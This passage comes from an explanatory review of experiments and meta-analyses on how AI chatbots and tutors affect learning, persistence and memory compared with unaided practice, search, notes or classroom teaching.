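An earlier experiment found no loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to beginners, some of whom could use Codex, an early and now outdated OpenAI model that wrote code. Those with Codex completed more of the tasks and made fewer errors. When they later worked without it, they did about as well as the others, and a week later they scored slightly but not significantly higher. This may be because learners had to modify code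 by hand after each task in which Codex could write it, so they could not get through the lessons by pasting alone.

### Ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied what happens when people lose access to an AI assistant. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 beside the problems, and because it had already been given the solutions, they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

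The second experiment added a short test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

| Test without AI | Solved, control group | Solved, former AI users | Skipped, control group | Skipped, former AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Third experiment, reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

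All of these differences are significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

Liu and colleagues gave the control group no AI and asked them not to use any other source, so their experiments compare a chatbot with unaided practice, not with a search engine. They are similar to studies such as a school mathematics trial in which pupils who had practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it. Search might replace less practice than a chatbot does, because someone who finds a page about fractions usually still has to do the sum, but the experiments did not test this.

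The first experiment exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the control group, this removed people who could not do fractions, but in the AI group such people could stay in by copying the chatbot's answers. Altogether, they excluded 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they used the starting test to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

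In the second experiment, 61% of people who had the AI said they mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm is concentrated among people who take direct answers. They caution that this part of the evidence is not necessarily causal, and another of their results supports that caution. People who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although both groups had worked unaided. Those who ignored the AI were evidently better at fractions or more determined than average, even though the starting test had shown no significant difference.

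Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few minutes of instant answers, ordinary work feels slow and people give up sooner. Practice is a simpler explanation for at least some of the gap, because the control group had worked through the earlier problems themselves and had seen the correct solution after every mistake. The researchers also had to trust people not to use AI during the test. In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin on one online platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

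It is too early to call this a loss of skill, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Most adults who could do fractions before the 13-minute experiment could presumably still do them the next day. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish between failing to acquire a skill and skill decay, which is losing a skill one already has. They consider both possible with AI, depending on how people use it.

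Chatbots can also improve unaided results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it. Here too, participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

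### The Google effect

Researchers worried about memory and search engines long before ChatGPT. In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments on what became known as the Google effect. They found that people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it, but were better at remembering where to find it. They also found that hard trivia questions made people think of the internet.

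The second finding has not held up well. In that experiment, people answered easy or hard questions and then identified the colour in which words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to do this for words such as "Google", which suggested that they were already thinking about the internet. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records a failed attempt in 2018 to reproduce this result (p = 0.45 with all the data). Sparrow objected that the new study repeated words and used outdated ones, since the original experiment dated from 2006.

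Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, repeated the experiment with current words, showing each only once. The results from 89 people were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. Hesselmann nevertheless told Nature that Google effects are "plausible", while calling for a higher standard of research.

Neither replication tested the finding about memory, which is the one that concerns learners. Later experiments found that people remember information better if they think a computer has deleted it than if they think it has been saved, but only after they had learned through practice that saving worked reliably. In other experiments, people who saved one file remembered the next file better, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. Offloading can therefore help memory for new material,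 which is consistent with premise 4 of the argument.

KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence* reports that people remember answers better if they think about a question before they look it up, even if they don't know the answer. Yet four out of five people in a 2022 study preferred to search first.

People already rely on search engines for information they would otherwise have to remember, and chatbots may increase that reliance. A searcher who forgets why sprays are riskier than creams may remember that the regulator's page explains it, and can go back to the same text. A chatbot user who asks again may get a different explanation, and has less reason to remember a particular source.

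People who leave some of their remembering to a tool do not necessarily end up knowing less than people who never used one. In Akgun and Toker's study, students worked out how to advise a company on privacy. Three weeks later, those who had used ChatGPT scored 64.5%, those who had used Google scored 63.1%, and those who had worked without a tool scored 45.9%.

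## Chatbots and study methods that make the learner do the work

People usually ask a chatbot for an answer and get one. But a chatbot can also reply with a question or a hint, or withhold the answer until the learner has tried. The shallower learning found in some experiments could therefore come from the chatbot itself or from the way people normally use it.

One view is that learners lose out whenever a machine does the synthesis, however well designed it is. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) offers an argument for this view by dividing work with a tool into three stages: framing the problem, working it out and interpreting the result. A calculator does only the second stage, while an LLM can do all three. If people learn by going through these stages themselves, adding links or a friendlier tone will not help once the chatbot has done the work. Users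 of the version of ChatGPT with live links still had shallower knowledge than searchers, which fits this view.

On the other view, the loss occurs because chatbots give finished answers on request, and designers can prevent it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) argues that AI can support learning when its design prohibits "answer substitution" and emphasises strategy and reflection. Voinea and colleagues also think design matters, and want chatbots to include features such as reflective questions. The programmers who asked an assistant only about concepts learned about as much as those without it, which fits this view.

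A researcher could choose between the two views by comparing people who search the web with people who use a chatbot designed to make them work, and testing everyone later without tools. The results would favour the second view if the chatbot users did as well as the searchers, and the first if they did worse with every design tried.

However, a chatbot that withholds the answer no longer does the synthesis, so its success would be compatible with both views. To distinguish them, a trial needs a chatbot that still writes the summary but also gives the learner work to do. For example, it could ask a student to guess whether sunscreen sprays or creams are riskier, then show a summary that reconciles the regulator's claims with the campaigners'. Most trials of specially designed tutors have instead tested withholding the answer.

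### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes the best-known of these trials, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The trial randomly assigned about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to one of three conditions. Some classes used GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints, and the rest had only their textbook and notes.

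Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. The students worked on practice problems with whatever help their class had, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

The earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the control group's average scores and the estimated differences for the other two groups. The following table is calculated from those figures.

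| Part of the session | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Examination, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam.

The 17% loss is only 5.4 points out of 100, because the average score was low. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, and the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1 point to a loss of about 10. For GPT Tutor, it runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. The hints therefore largely removed the harm, but the students gained little or nothing from a tool that had more than doubled their practice scores.

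Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their hidden instructions. GPT Base's instructions were to help the student through the problem and follow the student's requests carefully. GPT Tutor's instructions were to ask for the student's work so far before helping, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. They also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

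GPT Tutor was therefore more accurate and gave away fewer answers, and either difference could explain the results. To find out which mattered, Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time, but they found no significant evidence that its reasoning errors lowered scores on the matching exam problems. They concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" and copied its answers.

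This is the most likely explanation, but the trial does not prove it. In the same analysis, the estimated loss on problems that GPT-4 always got right is 3.5 points, which is not significantly different from zero. Current models would rarely make mistakes in school mathematics, but by these estimates, their greater accuracy would remove only about a third of the harm.

The students misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the examination than the control group. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not.

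### The same practice software with and without AI

A larger trial in Tennessee makes it easier to tell what the AI contributed. In March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues had more than 6,000 middle-school students practise mathematics on a website with short videos, problems, feedback and worked solutions (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). They randomly gave some students an AI tutor that appeared beside the exercises and was designed to avoid direct answers. The others used the same website without it.

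The researchers also randomly assigned some students to a mastery rule, which required them to give three correct answers in a row before moving on. They expected this rule to give students a reason to understand the tutor's help, because a student who copied one answer would still face the next problem.

On the first exercise, the rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions on average and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. But students under the rule did not do clearly better on a test a week later.

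Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly, completing about one question fewer on the first exercise, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. Under the mastery rule, students with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on material from the first exercise than students without it. They did no better on material they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice rather than from a difference between the groups.

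This gain was only marginally significant, and about as small as the benefit of having practised the topic at all. Students with the tutor did at least as well as those without it, which offers some support for the view that good design can prevent a loss. The result also suggests that a tutor has to do more than withhold answers if students are to learn much more from it than from ordinary software.

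Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that GPT Tutor may have produced no gain in Turkey because students lost interest when they realised it would not give them the answers. Bastani and colleagues' records make this unlikely. Students sent more messages to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base, the number grew over the four sessions, and they spent 13% more time with it. Perhaps the hints let students skip the steps they later had to find for themselves, though neither trial tested this.

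A follow-up study by Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung varied the problems students received rather than the help. Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* reports that one group worked through a standard sequence of problems, while an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of the other group's problems to each student's performance and use of an AI tutor. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam. This fits research on desirable difficulties and the expertise reversal effect, which imply that the right amount of help depends on what the learner can already do.

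### An AI tutor and a physics class

The most favourable result for a designed tutor comes from a two-week trial at Harvard, which Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran in 2023 with 194 students in an introductory physics course. Scientific Reports published the study in 2025. In this crossover trial, each student studied either surface tension or fluid flow with an AI tutor and the other topic in class, so the researchers could compare the two methods in the same students.

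The class was a strong comparison for the AI tutor. Kestin teaches by active learning, in which students work on problems with their peers and get feedback before the lecturer explains anything. According to KQED, he gave the AI tutor's users the same activities and gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Miller describes the course as already "very, very well taught".

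The preprint *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* reports that students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. "Twice as much" refers to the improvement over what students knew before the lesson, so the difference in final scores could be large or small. If the class raised scores from 40 to 50 points, twice the gain would take them to 60, but if the class raised them only to 43, it would take them to 46.

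The trial cannot show that the LLM made the difference, because students used the tutor alone at home and at their own pace. In class, a student who already understood a problem had to wait for everyone else. Good interactive worksheets with the same feedback might have helped as well. The trial also covered only two topics in two weeks, so it provides little evidence of what students would remember at the end of a course or how they would use the tutor once it was no longer new.

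Kestin had already chosen and ordered the content and prepared the feedback, so students did not have to find or compare sources. They still learned a great deal, because they had to solve the problems. This counts against the idea that learners must always synthesize the material themselves, at least in a subject like introductory physics, where they show understanding by solving problems. This result may apply less to a question such as the safety of sunscreen, where students also need to learn to compare conflicting sources.

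The researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce difficult material before class, so teachers can spend class time on advanced problems and group projects. Kestin told KQED he did not mean that AI should replace professors or ordinary teaching. The University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics* likewise treats the result as an argument for using AI outside the classroom.

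### Taking notes beside a chatbot

A simpler way to make learners work is to let the chatbot answer freely and give them another task, such as taking notes. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England, and analysed the results of 344 of them in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*.

Each pupil studied two passages of just under 400 words, one about apartheid in South Africa and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All of them studied one passage with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which could define words, explain ideas or summarise the text. For the other passage, one group took notes without a chatbot, and the other group used the chatbot and took notes. Three days later, the pupils took an unannounced test on both passages.

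| Average score after three days | First group: chatbot | First group: notes | Second group: chatbot | Second group: chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the passage (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Notes alone beat the chatbot on all three measures, with d = 0.44 for facts, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall. Taking notes as well as using the chatbot also helped with facts and comprehension, but much less (d = 0.13 and 0.14, both only just significant), and made no difference to free recall.

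The benefit may have been smaller partly because about a quarter of the pupils in the combined condition copied most of their notes from the chatbot. Kreijkes and colleagues propose that pupils question the chatbot first and then take notes without it, or that the software block pasting. Some evidence from programming courses supports blocking pasting. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) reports that being able to copy and paste led students to seek solutions and reduced their learning.

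The results support both views a little. Pupils remembered more from a chatbot session when they also took notes, so adding notes recovered some of the learning. But notes alone had a significantly larger advantage over the chatbot alone than the combination did. That comparison is indirect, because no pupil tried both notes alone and the combination, and it comes from a condition in which copying was easy.

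Pupils used the chatbot for more than avoiding work. Ninety percent asked at least once for more detail or background, with questions such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The test covered only the passages, so it did not measure anything else they learned this way. The trial also had no group that only read the passages, so it cannot show whether the chatbot did harm or was merely less useful than notes.

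Pupils in the first group rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes, although it led to lower scores. Kreijkes and colleagues write that most of them preferred the chatbot, but only 42% did, while 27% preferred notes and the rest were undecided or had no preference. In the second group, half preferred combining the chatbot with notes, and 16% preferred the chatbot alone. Teachers who want pupils to take notes may therefore meet less resistance if they also allow a chatbot.

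None of these trials compared a chatbot with web search. The alternative was a textbook and notes in the Turkish trial, the same software without AI in the Tennessee trial, a class in the Harvard trial, and note-taking in the English trial. The trials can show that a chatbot's design matters, but not whether a well-designed one teaches as much as searching.

### Study modes and answering first

Commercial chatbots now offer study modes, which ask questions and give hints before explaining. GPT Tutor had similar instructions, so the Turkish trial is a useful guide to what these modes might achieve. However, GPT Tutor also had a teacher's solution to each problem and a list of pupils' common mistakes, which commercial study modes usually lack.

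A student can also leave a study mode at any time. In Turkey, a teacher and a member of staff watched the class to make sure that nobody opened another website. At home, nothing would stop a student from switching to an ordinary chatbot. A study mode could therefore help the students who use it and still show only a weak effect on average, as with the source links that most people ignored.

In a more modest design, the chatbot asks the learner to attempt an answer first and then gives a full explanation. GPT Tutor did the first half, asking for the student's own work before it would help. In research on search engines, people remembered answers better if they had thought about the question before looking it up, which suggests that even a failed attempt can be worthwhile.

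Asking learners to attempt a problem before the explanation works more easily for mathematics than for an unfamiliar subject. Someone who has studied fractions can begin a problem, but a person who has never heard of nanoparticles may have nothing to attempt. According to cognitive load theory, the chatbot should then explain first and ask the learner to apply the explanation afterwards, for example to face powder. This chatbot would still synthesise the information for the learner, so comparing its users with people who use search engines would be a fair test of the two views.

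### Why pooled results look better

A 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues averaged the results of 62 studies and found that ChatGPT improved academic performance by g = 0.70, where g is d corrected for small samples. Wang and Fan's meta-analysis of 51 studies, published the same year, found a larger effect of 0.87. In *Color Me Confounded* (2026), Lawson, Martella and colleagues point out that these figures would make ChatGPT more effective than software built solely for tutoring.

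Most of the studies behind these averages compared ChatGPT with traditional teaching or no extra tool, rather than with a search engine, so the averages don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which chatbot users learned less than searchers. In Akgun and Toker's study, students using ChatGPT were clearly better at advising a company than students without a tool, but only as good as students using Google. The same ChatGPT scores would therefore count as a large benefit in a study that compared them only with the no-tool group, and as no difference in one that compared them only with the Google group.

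Some studies also let students use ChatGPT during the test, so they measure assisted performance, which can be a misleading guide to learning. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, the plain chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by about 0.5 standard deviations, but the same students scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the control group in the examination.

Research on calculators found a similar pattern. According to Voinea and colleagues, pupils who practised with calculators improved consistently if they could also use them in the test. Those tested without calculators gained very little, but did not get worse.

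Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, reviewed Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis and objected that many studies did not clearly describe how students used ChatGPT or what the control group did. Many of the tests also had no clear link to lasting learning. They conclude that nobody can yet attribute the gains to ChatGPT with confidence, and that the average could be too low or too high.

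Lawson and colleagues then checked the individual studies in both meta-analyses to see whether the ChatGPT and control groups had the same teaching methods, learning time and practice for the test. Often the groups differed, or the published articles gave too little information to tell, including in many studies that found an advantage for ChatGPT. Richard Clark's objection to studies of classroom computers therefore applies here too.

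*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* re-examined Wang and Fan's meta-analysis for publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. After correction, the effects were much smaller and there was no longer evidence of a benefit. The journal that published the meta-analysis retracted it in April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editors' confidence in its results. Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis has not been retracted, but many of the objections apply to it too.

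An average can also hide differences between learners. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?* combined 29 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.61. The effect was 0.86 for students who were good at planning and monitoring their own learning, and 0.28 for those who were not. If this pattern is real, voluntary study modes may mostly attract students who would have used an ordinary chatbot sensibly.

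### What a prediction interval adds

An average may reveal little about any particular course, as a review of health education shows. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, Lai, Lim and colleagues (2026) found 66 randomised trials of AI in subjects such as medicine, nursing and dentistry. Twelve of them, with 955 students, tested whether LLM-based learning aids affected theoretical knowledge. These aids answered questions, explained material and gave feedback.

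Across the twelve trials, students with an LLM scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on average (a standardised mean difference, interpreted like d). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.94, so the average effect is probably positive. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the true effect in a new, similar setting, runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so the effect in a new course could be anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit.

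The two intervals differ because they answer different questions:

confidence interval = average ± 2.2 × SE

prediction interval = average ± 2.2 × √(SE² + τ²)

SE, the standard error, measures how uncertain the average is, and τ (tau) measures how much the true effect varies from one setting to another. The 2.2 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with twelve trials. The published intervals imply an SE of about 0.18 and a τ of about 0.58, so the first interval extends about 0.4 on either side of the average and the second about 1.3.

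If researchers ran a hundred more trials of the same kind, SE would shrink and the confidence interval would narrow. The prediction interval would stay wide, because τ reflects real differences between courses, chatbots and ways of using them. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average, these figures imply that the effect would be negative in nearly one setting in five. The losses in some direct comparisons are therefore compatible with a positive average.

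Lai and colleagues rate the certainty of even this average as very low. Of the 66 trials, 24 were single sessions of under three hours, and most measured results immediately, so they provide little evidence about retention. In 39 trials, the control group received the existing teaching. Only 18 trials clearly gave the control group the same content without AI.

Four of the trials had two control groups, one that searched for information online and one that used the institution's standard resources. Lai and colleagues used only the standard-resources group in their analysis, so a researcher would have to go back to the original trials to compare these students' learning with AI and with web search.
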